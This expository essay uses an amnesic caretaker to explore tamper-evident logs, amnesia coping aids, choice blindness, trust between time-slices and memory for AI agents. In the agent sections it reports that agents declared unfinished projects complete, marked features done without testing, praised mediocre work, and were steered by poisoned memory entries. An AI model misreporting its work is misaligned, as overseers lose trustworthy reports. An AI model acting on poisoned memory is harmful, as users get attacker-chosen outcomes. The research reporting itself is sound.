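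Erasure also reduces F. If the caretaker catches the merchant cheating on Tuesday but forgets by Wednesday, he keeps her as a customer, especially if he tears out the page where she recorded the fraud. If F falls to 20, she has to check half of his bills, and if it falls to zero, she has to check them all. So when she catches him, she should change the lock or tell the village the same day.

### Protecting every entry with a digest

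Cryptography can expose even a single altered entry. Suppose the notebook is a file on a computer in the kitchen. Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from a similar problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Inventors used to prove when they had an idea by keeping a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which are hard to alter without leaving signs, but a digital file can be altered without leaving any such signs.

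The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. The digest is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same digest. A common modern function produces a digest of 64 characters. Each night the caretaker computes the digest of her file and scratches it inside a locket, which she wears to bed. In the morning she computes the file's digest again and compares it with the one in the locket. If the merchant has changed even a comma, the two will differ.

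The locket is her trusted memory, the small store that survives erasure and that no tamperer can alter. If she left the digest beside the computer instead, the merchant could change the file, compute a new digest and replace hers with it. She doesn't need to keep the digest secret, since knowing it won't help him find another text that matches. She also needs a computer that calculates correctly and a habit of looking in the locket. She can't rely on an instruction in the file to remind her to look, because he could delete it.

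With a hash chain, she can update the digest without processing the whole file again. The computer calculates each new digest from the latest entry and the previous digest:

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, entry j),

where H is the hash function. Changing entry 12 changes Y₁₂, and therefore Y₁₃ and every later digest, so the last one protects all the entries and their order. Haber and Stornetta used such a chain to stop a time-stamping company from backdating documents, since each customer's certificate contained information from the one before. They noted that a cheat could still prepare an entire false chain. Every link in it would be correct, just as every link would be in a notebook that the merchant had rewritten from the first page. Only a digest from outside the chain can expose it.

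Other people can hold that digest. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested printing it in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety put these ideas into use in 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the current digest circled in the *New York Times*. A caretaker who published her digest this way would not need a locket, provided she knew which newspaper to look in and which digest was hers.

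A digest that has to last for decades can also fail because someone breaks its hash function. The 1991 paper cites Ronald Rivest's MD4 as a hash function that seemed reasonably secure, but by the mid-1990s a cryptographer had found different texts with the same MD4 digest. Haber and Stornetta had foreseen such failures and proposed renewing old certificates with a better function before anybody broke the old one. Bayer and colleagues corrected the method a year later by having the new stamp cover the document and its certificate together. If the stamp covered only the certificate, a forger who could break the old function could attach that certificate to a different document.

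### Protecting entries with a key

The caretaker could avoid scratching a new digest into her locket every night by keeping a secret key there instead. She would use the key to compute a code for each entry, called a message authentication code. Without the key, the merchant can't produce a valid code for a false entry. The key can stay the same for years, but the locket must now be private as well as unalterable, because anyone who reads the key can forge any entry.

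A digital signature uses two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures. A self that only reads the notebook needs just the public key, which the merchant may see but must not be able to replace. A self that writes in the notebook still has to keep the private key secret from him.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to limit the damage from a stolen key by erasing keys on purpose. In the caretaker's case, she and the neighbour would agree on a starting key, A₀, on Sunday. When she makes an entry, the computer adds it to a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code for the chain's latest digest. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old one:

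Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).

If the merchant breaks in on Thursday, he finds only the key for the next entry. He can't run the hash function backwards to recover Wednesday's keys, so the neighbour, who can compute every key from A₀, will notice if he rewrites Wednesday's entries. The caretaker has to protect each key only until the next entry is written, but the neighbour has to protect A₀ for as long as the log matters.

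Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once the merchant controls the computer, he can write whatever he likes in later entries. He can also delete the log, and the neighbour won't find out until the next inspection. But he can't pass off a shortened log as a finished one, because a finished log ends with a closing entry, and he doesn't have the key to forge one at an earlier point.

### Checking one entry without reading the rest

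A computer has to process a whole file to compare it with its digest, even if the caretaker wants only one entry. In the early 1990s Manuel Blum and four colleagues asked how much of this reading a computer could avoid. They proposed a memory checker, a program with a small reliable memory that stands between a user and a large unreliable store. When the user asks for an item, the program should return either the correct item or a warning, with only a small chance of error.

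An online checker has to catch a wrong answer before the user receives it, while an offline checker only has to report, by the end of a series of requests, that something went wrong somewhere. The caretaker needs an online checker for an entry about gas, because she may light a match straight after reading it. An offline checker is enough for the monthly accounts, since she can still correct a payment later. Offline checking also takes far fewer extra reads and writes. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa note in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that a constant number per request, on average, can be enough even against a tamperer with unlimited computing power.

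Online checkers face a stricter limit. Let n be the size of the record in bits, s the size of the trusted memory and q the number of bits the checker reads for each request. Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, proved that, against a tamperer with unlimited computing power,

s × q ≥ c × n

for some constant c. A simple method comes close to this limit. The checker divides the record into chunks of q bits and keeps a short fingerprint of each chunk in its trusted memory, along with the randomly chosen function that produced the fingerprints. When the user wants an entry, it reads that entry's chunk and compares fingerprints. A record of a million bits in chunks of 1,000 requires 1,000 fingerprints. With chunks of 10,000 it requires only 100, but the checker has to read ten times as much for each entry.

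Error-correcting codes can't overcome the limit. They help when a tamperer changes only a limited part of the record, but here the tamperer may replace the whole record with a correctly encoded version of a different one.

The caretaker can do much better if she assumes that the merchant's computing power is limited. Bayer and colleagues describe the method, a hash tree, which Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of public keys. If there are 1,024 entries, the computer hashes each one, then hashes the digests in pairs, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of pairing, one digest is left, and the caretaker scratches it into her locket. To check an entry later, the computer needs the entry and the digest that was paired with its branch in each of the ten rounds. It recalculates the final digest from these and compares it with the one in the locket. The merchant himself can supply the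 ten digests, because if he changes any of them, the result won't match. With a million entries, the computer needs only twenty digests to check one.

Boyle and colleagues proved that no online checker can do much better, whatever cryptography it uses. Unless the trusted memory is nearly as large as the record, the number of reads and writes per request has to grow at least as fast as log n/log log n. Naor and Rothblum showed that any checker that beats their own limit depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptography routinely relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist. Van Dam and Yuan (2009), in *Quantum Online Memory Checking*, designed a checker that beats the same limit in a different way, by using quantum bits for its trusted memory.

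### Old pages that are genuine

Suppose the caretaker signs the whole file with a key every night. On Monday she owes the merchant money, and he copies the signed file. On Tuesday she pays him and records it. That night he replaces the current file with Monday's copy. On Wednesday she pays him again, because the signature on the old file is still valid.

This is a rollback, in which someone presents an old but authentic record as the current one. *Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, describes an attacker who undoes a user's password change by restoring an earlier state of the program that checks passwords. A permanent key in the locket would not expose the merchant's trick, but a digest would, because it changes with every entry.

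The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. As Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) describe in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, the computer calculates a digest of the data, adds the counter's current value, and then hashes and signs the result. When it reads the data back, it checks the signature and whether the number matches the counter. If Monday's file contains the number 41 and the counter now shows 42, the file is out of date.

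A counter can also lock an agent out of its own records. Parno and colleagues point out that if a computer fails after advancing the counter but before saving the new file, the newest saved file will be one number behind and the computer will always reject it. The same would happen if the caretaker advanced the counter and fell asleep before saving.

If she instead saves file 42 first and falls asleep before advancing the counter, the next self will reject it, go back to file 41 and write another file 42. The merchant can then choose between two signed files with the same number. Memoir, a system by Parno and colleagues, keeps a short summary of all past requests in trusted memory. After a crash, it lets the program repeat the interrupted request but not substitute a different one.

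Trusted memory in real machines is very limited. Parno and colleagues found that most of the security chips then in use had only 1,280 bytes of protected memory, which wore out after about 100,000 writes. A program that wrote to it once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. Burke and colleagues report that most recent secure processors have no trusted counter, so they need help from another device or service. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *ROTE* that a single machine can't prevent rollback efficiently, and propose that several machines help one another. Similarly, the caretaker could tell three neighbours the latest number each evening and ask them for it in the morning.

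An agent sometimes has a good reason to return to an earlier state, for instance when new boiler settings turn out badly. Burke and colleagues criticise earlier systems for treating every such return as an attack. Their system requires authorisation for each return and logs it as a new event, including who did it and why. The caretaker can do the same by copying Monday's settings into file 43 with an explanation, so her successors know about the settings that failed.

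### Authentic entries can be false

All these methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since its author wrote it, but they can't show that the entry was true. If Monday's caretaker misread the gas gauge or left out the crack in the pump, her digest will still match and her signature will still be valid. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey makes this point about his own method, saying that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". In the formula 1/(1 + t), cryptography can remove the merchant's contribution to t, but not that of the caretaker's own mistakes and lies.

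Copies held by other people can't correct a false entry either, but they can replace a missing page, whereas a digest can only reveal that it is missing. The people holding the copies may be dishonest too. Haber and Stornetta suggested using the document's own digest to select the witnesses, so that a cheat can't pick people who will lie for him. If half the possible witnesses are dishonest and the digest selects forty, he would have to try about a trillion versions of the document to find one with only dishonest witnesses.

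To check whether an entry was true, the caretaker needs evidence that doesn't come from the entry itself. Suppose a tank is as likely to be full as empty, and her notebook records a reading of "full" from a gauge that is right 90% of the time. She should be 90% confident that the tank is full. If a second gauge, equally accurate and with unrelated faults, also reads "full", her confidence should rise to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If the second reading is only the neighbour's copy of the first, her confidence should stay at 90%.

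If she repeats the work, she will catch a careless slip, but she is likely to repeat any deeper mistake because her habits of reasoning survive the erasure. She would learn more by using a different method or asking someone else to do the work.

An agent can often check a result without redoing all the work. *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders, 2018) presents such checks for very large calculations. To check a list of totals for many customers, the program assigns the customers at random to a few groups. For each group, it adds up the original payments and the claimed totals, divides both sums by the same random number, and compares only the remainders. The program never rejects a correct list. With 37 groups and a suitable range of divisors, a wrong list passes one round at most about 3% of the time, and three rounds at most about 0.003%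 of the time.

Some results are easier to check if they come with a certificate, meaning extra information that helps show they are correct. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders warn that the certificate may contain the same flaw as the result, so the program has to verify the certificate too. They also point out that a checker can't detect errors that were in the data before the calculation began. If the caretaker wrote down the wrong meter reading in March, her annual total can pass every round of checking. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the entry with other evidence, such as the supplier's reading for the same month.

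## How do people with amnesia and AI agents manage in practice?

The caretaker remembers each day until nightfall, and she understands her condition. Few people with severe amnesia have both advantages, and those who manage well tend to rely on routines that took months or years to build. Some AI agents also start each session with no memory of the last, and their developers have had to work out what an agent should leave for its next session.

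### A diary its author did not believe

Clive Wearing, an English musician and scholar, lost nearly all his memory in 1985, when a herpes virus infected his brain. He could remember new experiences for only a few seconds. *Prisoner of Consciousness* (Wilson and Wearing, 1995) reports that for more than eight years he had believed he had just woken up.

Wearing recorded his awakenings in a diary. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) quotes entries in which he is "properly awake" at 2:10 p.m., "finally awake" at 2:14 and "completely awake" at 2:35. In another entry, which he later crossed out, he puts his first awakening at 9:40 p.m., "despite my previous claims."

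The neurologist Oliver Sacks is not the safest source for such details. *The Lies and Falsifications of Oliver Sacks*, a blog post about Rachel Aviv's reporting in the *New Yorker*, recounts that Aviv found admissions of fabrication in Sacks's private journals. But Wearing's wife Deborah describes the same habit in a 1998 film from the publisher Macmillan. Wearing would write down the time and that he was awake for the first time, then notice an entry from two minutes earlier. He would say, "No, I wasn't awake then. That wasn't me," then cross out the old entry and underline the new one.

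*Clive Wearing* (Lowes, 2012) adds that Wearing recognised the handwriting in the diary as his own. When people asked about the old entries, he insisted that he had been unconscious when he wrote them. A signature on each entry would not have helped, because he already accepted that he had written them and still rejected what they said.

Sacks points out that people with amnesia can usually infer what they have been doing from clues such as an empty coffee cup or a diary entry in their own hand. Wearing had such clues every few minutes, but he seems to have treated his lack of any memory of being awake as proof that he had not been awake. The caretaker can avoid this mistake because she knows she would remember nothing of Monday whatever had happened, so her lack of memory is not evidence of what happened that day.

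Even if he had believed the diary, he would have found almost nothing in it to act on. His habits helped him more. By 2005 he could walk to the bathroom or the dining room alone, though he got lost if he stopped to think about the way. He could make his wife coffee even though he couldn't say where the cups were.

### Living by a notebook and an alarm

A young American woman with severe amnesia did much better. She had a prolonged seizure after a car accident in 1991, and two weeks after entering a rehabilitation programme in Phoenix at the age of 24, she still could not find the toilets. *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, by Kime, Lamb and Wilson, describes how the staff gave her a datebook and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to read it.

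The datebook held a daily log, maps, her therapists' names, the purpose of each session and instructions for using the watch. Staff wrote out the steps of almost every task she faced, then watched her try them to check that the instructions were detailed enough. They also gave her messages to carry between therapists so that she would practise looking things up. At first she resisted the chime, and she was embarrassed to carry the book in public.

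In the first three weeks, she checked the datebook after 47.6% of the chimes, even with a lot of prompting, so an entry for a particular hour had about an even chance of going unread. After 64 days in the programme, she completed a full week of checking it after every chime without help. Kime and colleagues report the same 100% rate 4, 7 and 13 months after she went home.

One weakness of these figures is that the perfect score may depend partly on an amnesic person's record of her own checks. At first, a check counted only if her mother or the staff had initialled it, but after 33 days the patient began to keep the tally herself. However, another test supports the figures. It required her to carry out several tasks on time, and her score rose from 40% to 80% and then to 90%. She took no notes the first time. By the last session she was taking notes and checking them without prompting, although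 she did not remember having taken the test before or having learned the habit.

She also extended the system. The staff introduced a monthly calendar only in her last two months. Her use of it fell after she left but rose again from about the sixth month, without help from staff or family. She sent her occupational therapist a birthday card in each of the next two years.

Another patient, whom researchers call Angie, built her system largely alone. A car crash in 1985 left her unable to form lasting memories of events. *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (Duff, Wszalek and colleagues, 2008) reports that she had a memory score of 49 and an IQ of 126, on scales where the average is 100. According to Lemonick's *Forgotten, but Not Gone*, she married after the crash, helped to raise three stepchildren and worked as a project manager, although she could not say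 what her projects were about.

Angie relied on extensive notes, colour-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar, and kept information in more than one place. In meetings she asked each staff member to report, wrote down the answer and repeated it aloud. Her colleagues took this for an open style of leadership. Repeating the answers also let them correct her notes before she forgot the conversation.

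Her system worked badly when something unexpected happened. She learned the routes from home to the supermarket and from home to her children's schools, but could not drive from the supermarket to a school, and when she met a detour, she went back home. She also remembered some conclusions but not the reasons for them. She warned the researchers that one co-worker would "stab you in the back" but could not say why she thought so, much like the caretaker faced with an unexplained padlock. She found the effort exhausting and retired early.

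Duff and colleagues stress Angie's insight into her own impairment, but Lemonick's account of the artist Lonni Sue Johnson suggests that a notebook can help someone who lacks that insight. Johnson says her memory is pretty good. Yet she carries a schedule everywhere, reads it several times an hour, ticks off what she has done and adds what she learns. If someone asks about tomorrow, she says she has to check. The habit of looking seems to matter more here than a correct belief about why she needs to look, though Johnson, unlike Angie, cannot live independently.

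The reader also has to be able to understand the entries. Henry Molaison ("H.M."), the best-known amnesic patient, apparently never made or used written reminders. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found them hard to write and to understand later.

A good system of memory aids can take years to develop. A man known as JC, who lost his memory at 20 after an aneurysm burst, developed an elaborate set of external aids over ten years. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports that his immediate recall is normal but that he scores zero after a delay. He co-wrote the case report, *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997), which was compiled from notes that he, his aunt and his psychologist had kept, so it does not rely only on his own account of those years.

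### Reminders that arrive by themselves

These are single cases, and the patients in published cases may be the ones who did unusually well. A randomised trial of NeuroPage gives firmer evidence about one part of such a system, the alarm. NeuroPage sends people reminders at times arranged in advance, originally through a pager, so they do not have to remember to look anything up.

*Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2001) reports a crossover trial with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. Most had had a head injury or a stroke. After two weeks of baseline measurement, one group received pagers for seven weeks and then returned them, while the other group waited seven weeks and then received theirs. More than 80% of those who finished were significantly more successful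 at everyday tasks with the pager than at baseline.

Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2005), in *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system*, give detailed figures for the 63 participants with traumatic brain injuries. Each had chosen the tasks for which he or she needed reminders. The groups completed the following shares of their tasks:

| | Baseline | End of first seven weeks | End of second seven weeks |
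|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47.1% | 71.8% (with pager) | 67.2% (pager returned) |
| Waiting list first | 47.9% | 49.1% (still waiting) | 73.6% (with pager) |

The waiting group hardly changed until its pagers arrived, so neither time nor being in a trial explains the improvement. The first group kept about four-fifths of its gain after giving the pagers back. Seven weeks of prompts may have turned some tasks into habits, much as the chime did for Kime's patient, but the few weeks without pagers were too short to show how long such habits last. Most participants also had milder memory problems than Wearing or Angie.

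*Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018) later tested whether any regular message would work as well as a reminder. The 38 participants received reminders during one period and unrelated texts, such as news headlines, during another. They forgot 9% of the items in their daily diaries with reminders and 31% with the other texts. They also felt less distressed during the reminder period. But their answers to a questionnaire about everyday memory were almost identical in the two periods. The reminders may have helped with particular tasks without improving memory in general. People who forget things may also be poor judges of how often they forget.

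### People who remember can still accept an altered record

In all these cases the records were genuine. Psychologists have also studied what people with normal memories do when someone secretly alters a record of their choices.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

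In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people notice when their recorded moral opinions are reversed. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then used a conjuring trick to alter two of the statements, so that the marks beside them expressed the opposite view, and asked participants to explain their answers. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

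Only minutes had passed and nobody had erased the participants' memories, so they could have compared the form with what they remembered filling in. Instead, most seem to have looked at what they had apparently done and worked out why they would have done it. The caretaker reasons the same way about a freshly painted door, but she has to because she has no memory to check.

An altered record can change a person's memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a 2017 study, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters changed some of the answers by sleight of hand, discussed the changed answers with the participants, and then gave them a second questionnaire. Most participants missed the changes, and most of those people later remembered the film in a way that matched the false answers. If they had then checked the form against their memory, the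 false answers would have seemed correct.

These participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and most people never encounter a form that rewrites itself. Still, the results suggest that the caretaker's trouble with forged entries may not come only from her amnesia, since a better memory would help her only if she thought to consult it.

### AI agents that begin each session from nothing

A large language model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long programming project may not fit, so developers divide it into sessions, each starting without memory of the earlier ones. *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a way to connect the sessions. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

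The first session receives different instructions from the rest. It turns a short request, such as one to copy a well-known website, into files for later sessions. According to notes on a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), these include a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code with a message about each change. Each later session works on a small part of the project, saves its changes and updates the progress file.

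Anthropic introduced these files because agents kept making the same kinds of mistakes. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code with no explanation. In some later sessions, the agent saw how much was already built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

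The second of these failures resembles a mistake the caretaker could make on finding a freshly painted door, which shows that work has been done but not how much of the plan remains. The feature list supplies the missing plan. In Anthropic's example, it contained more than 200 features, and the first session marked them all as failing. Later sessions could change only that mark, and only after testing. An item nobody has dealt with therefore looks unfinished, just as the blank space under "engineer's verdict" no longer looked like good news. The developers stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

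At the start of each session, the agent reads the progress file and the version history and chooses an unfinished feature. Before adding anything, it starts the program and tests the basic functions. When building a copy of a chat website, for example, the agent opened a new chat, sent a message and checked that a reply came back. If the last session left the program broken, the agent finds out before it adds more code. This check works even if the notes from the previous session are incomplete or false, because it tests the program directly.

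The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the test. Anthropic found that agents ran small tests on separate pieces of code and still failed to notice when a feature did not work for a user. The agents did better once they had tools to operate the program in a browser.

### A fresh start or a running summary

When the context window fills up, the harness can clear it and start a new agent with a handoff note, which is an erasure in the caretaker's sense. Or it can replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and let the same session continue, which developers call compaction.

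An Anthropic post from March 2026 compares compaction with a full reset. Compaction preserves continuity, but after it Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context. The engineers call this "context anxiety". A full reset fixed the problem because the new session had plenty of room, but it took more time and computing, and it left the next agent with only the information in the handoff note and the files.

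A reset has another advantage over compaction when the record may be wrong. An agent that starts afresh with a note can treat it as someone else's report and check it against the files. After compaction, the summary replaces the conversation it describes, so an error in it is closer to rewriting the agent's memory than to erasing it. The agent can still check the files, but it has less reason to think of doing so.

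Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped wrapping up early, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one session with compaction. A harness is a kind of standing instruction, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to show that the assumptions a harness encodes about a model's weaknesses can go out of date.

The March post also reports that agents judging their own work praised it confidently even when a human could see that it was mediocre. Handoff notes could not solve this problem, so Anthropic gave the judging to a separate agent, the evaluator, which used the program as a customer would. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. One stage had 27 criteria, and the work was sent back if it missed the threshold for any of them.

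In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they did not matter and approved the work. After several rounds of changes to its instructions, it caught faults that someone glancing at the screen would have missed, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but recorded nothing.

Anthropic gave the full system and a single agent the same request, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its game did not respond to the controls. The full system's game worked, but the run cost more than twenty times as much. Each was run only once, and the engineer who built the system judged the results. The full system also had a planning agent, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the checking contributed. With the later Opus 4.6, the engineer found the evaluator unnecessary for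 tasks the model already handled reliably, but still helpful for harder ones.

### False entries in an agent's stored memory

The progress file is a simple form of stored memory. Many agents now have a larger store, to which software adds material after each session and from which it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of how agents cope with false entries, describes the cycle in two formulas. If Mₜ is the memory after session t, then

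Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

In the first, U is whatever process updates the memory, and τₜ is everything that happened in the session, including what the agent read. In the second, ρ is the process that retrieves material for the user's request xₜ, and cₜ is what the agent receives. A false statement that enters the memory in one session can therefore reach any later session. If it affects what the agent does in that session, the results also go into the memory.

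*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with and without false entries in their memory. Although the agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly without false entries, they shifted towards the answer an attacker wanted 55% to 67% of the time with false entries and no defence. False entries from other agents or software tools did more damage than those from users.

These rates depend on the test conditions. Earlier research reported an attack that stored false entries more than 95% of the time and changed behaviour more than 70% of the time on most tasks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that this work mostly used idealised settings, and found the attack much less effective when the memory already contained genuine entries. An agent with a long record of genuine entries may be harder to mislead than one that has just started, because a false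 entry has to compete with true ones for the agent's attention.

Defences have had mixed results. The same paper tested filtering entries by how trustworthy they seemed, and found the threshold hard to set because a strict filter could reject everything and a lenient one missed the subtler falsehoods. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defences against malicious instructions only partly protect against false memories. It also finds that agents do better on long tasks when they store and retrieve a lot, but that this gives false entries more chances to be saved and read. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated defences as an emerging field with little work so far.

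The signatures that protect the caretaker's notebook from the coal merchant would not solve this, because in many of these cases the agent itself reads something false while working and saves it in the usual way. The entry is then authentic and its recorded author is correct. A record of where the agent learned each thing would help more, since a later session could then give a claim from an unknown website less weight than a result the agent had tested.

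### Does the reader own the record, and does it check it?

Wearing recognised his handwriting but rejected the entries. The people in Hall and colleagues' survey recognised their forms and defended answers they had not given. In both cases the readers correctly identified the writer but misjudged the contents, so recognising a record as one's own is a poor guide to whether it is true.

Language models show some of the same bias toward their own records. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) had models answer a question and later answer it again. When a model could see its first answer, it became more confident in that answer and changed it less often. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, models abandoned it significantly more often than they abandoned their real answers. So they gave the recorded answer extra weight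 but still checked it against their other knowledge of the question.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested fifteen models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on a version of the choice-blindness experiment. After each model made a choice, the experimenters calmly attributed the other option to it, leaving its original reply in view where it could check it. Six of the models almost always caught the error. Among the others, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 1.5% of the time when its original reply included its reasoning, and 51.7% of the time when the reply contained only the choice. Three other models also did significantly worse without their reasoning, while one did better. For the four that did worse, as for the caretaker, a choice was harder to falsify when it was recorded with its reason.

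But models that could find the record of an earlier choice did not always stand by it. Some reliably corrected experimenters who calmly misdescribed the choice, yet gave it up when the experimenters described it correctly and pressed them to change it.

When people and software used records reliably, it was mostly because someone had set up a procedure in advance. Kime's patient read her datebook because the watch chimed, and a coding agent tests the program because its instructions require a test before new work. Most of the survey participants did not check when no procedure called for it, and neither did the agents that declared unfinished projects complete.

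Unlike most patients, the coding agent can check much of its record directly, by running the program to see whether yesterday's feature works. If Kime's patient reads in her datebook about a promise made over the telephone, she has to ask the other person what was said.

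## How does trust between time-slices differ from trust between different agents?

Kime's patient relied on her own earlier entries in the datebook, and also on her mother and the staff, who at first initialled them. The caretaker likewise has both Monday's note and the neighbour's word to go on, and remembers neither Monday nor the neighbour's past conduct. Yet her relation to Monday's self differs from her relation to the neighbour in several ways:

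| | Earlier and later self | Caretaker and neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Mostly shared, apart from present bias | May conflict |
| Reasoning | Nearly identical | Different habits and training |
| Communication | Forwards only | Both ways |
| Power to bind | Earlier self can bind the later one | Needs consent or a court |
| Power to punish | Later self can seldom reach the earlier one | Either can punish the other |
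| Reputation | Depends on records and traces | Depends on other people's memories |
| Exit | Neither can choose a different partner | Either can deal with someone else |

If the neighbour leaves an unclear note about a valve, the caretaker can walk over and ask him what he meant. If her own note from Monday is unclear, on Tuesday she can't ask the self who wrote it, and that self never learns of the problem. She can still make later notes clearer by leaving her successors an instruction such as "say which side you were standing on".

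Monday's caretaker can lock the storeroom without asking anyone. Tuesday's caretaker can cut off the lock, fill in a trench or drink the wine, but Monday's self will never know, so the prospect can influence her only if she foresees it. Retaliation also differs. A customer who punishes a dishonest merchant may get better service next time, or can shop elsewhere. Tuesday's caretaker has little reason to retaliate because, although she can ignore Monday's notes, she can't change what Monday's self did or choose a different past self.

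### When a later self does punish an earlier one

A later self may still penalise an earlier one if doing so suits her at the time. Philip Bond and Gustav Sigurdsson use this possibility in *Commitment Contracts* (2018, not the review of the same name). They consider a person who wants to commit to saving but also to be free to spend more when she really needs to. A contract can offer both if a great need for money today goes with a smaller need later.

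For example, suppose a bank will pay the caretaker 8 on Wednesday. She normally buys coal on Tuesday, but on Monday she can draw an advance in case the shed is already empty. If the shed isn't empty, she will be tempted to spend the advance on wine, which would be worth 1 to her after allowing for repayment. The bank therefore adds the condition that, after any advance, it will offer Tuesday's caretaker 6 immediately instead of 8 on Wednesday.

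If Monday's self spends the advance on wine, Tuesday's self will need cash for coal. With her present-bias factor of 0.7, waiting for the 8 is worth only 5.6 to her, so she will take the 6 immediately. Monday's self counts the resulting loss of 2 as 1.4, which is more than the wine is worth, so she leaves the advance alone. If she spends the advance honestly, on coal, Tuesday's self will have less use for cash. The 6 will then be worth only 5 to her, so she will wait for the 8, and Monday's self faces no penalty for taking the advance.

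The contract works only if the selves share some knowledge. Monday's caretaker must know that the offer is coming and predict the response, and Tuesday's must know whether she still has to buy coal. After an erasure, they can learn this from a letter from the bank and a look in the shed. If nothing showed whether she still needed coal, Tuesday's self would make the same choice either way, and the contract could not separate honest advances from dishonest ones.

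### Giving money to a stranger and to a later self

In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe measured trust between strangers who had no contract, no chance to punish each other and no reputation to protect. Each of two anonymous players received $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player then decided how much to return. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing, so the first would send nothing.

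In fact, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average was $5.16, according to EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. On average they got back 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partners had sent. First players have also lost money on average in many later studies (Ashraf et al., 2006, *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*).

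Suppose Monday's caretaker plays this game with Tuesday's. Tuesday's caretaker can't return anything, because Monday is over. But if Monday's caretaker values a dollar in Tuesday's hands at 70 cents, every dollar she sends is worth $2.10 to her, so she should send all ten. Any value above a third of a dollar would be enough. A stranger has to return a third of the tripled money for the sender to break even, and the second players returned about 30%.

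Monday's caretaker therefore needs Tuesday's self to use the money well, but doesn't need her to be grateful. If she expects Tuesday's self to waste more than about half of the money, she should keep it.

Berg and colleagues also ran a version in which players first read a report of what the 32 earlier pairs had done. First players sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but now made an average profit of $1.10. The increase in the amounts returned was significant only at the 10% level, so this is weak evidence that a record of other people's conduct makes people more trustworthy. If it does, a notebook recording how earlier selves treated their successors might encourage the caretaker to treat hers well, even though they can't thank her.

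### Does it matter that they are the same person?

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* argues that when we judge whether a person's beliefs are rational, we should treat her other time-slices much like other people. The first part of this thesis, Synchronicity, is that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. The second, Impartiality, is that your opinions about what your other selves believe should play the same role in your thinking as your opinions about what other people believe.

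Hedden illustrates the apparent difference with Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference can hold just as many views without anyone being irrational. Hedden argues that this is because the physicists have different evidence, and that if they all had exactly the same evidence, they ought to agree too. His argument relies on Uniqueness, the disputed principle that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of beliefs.

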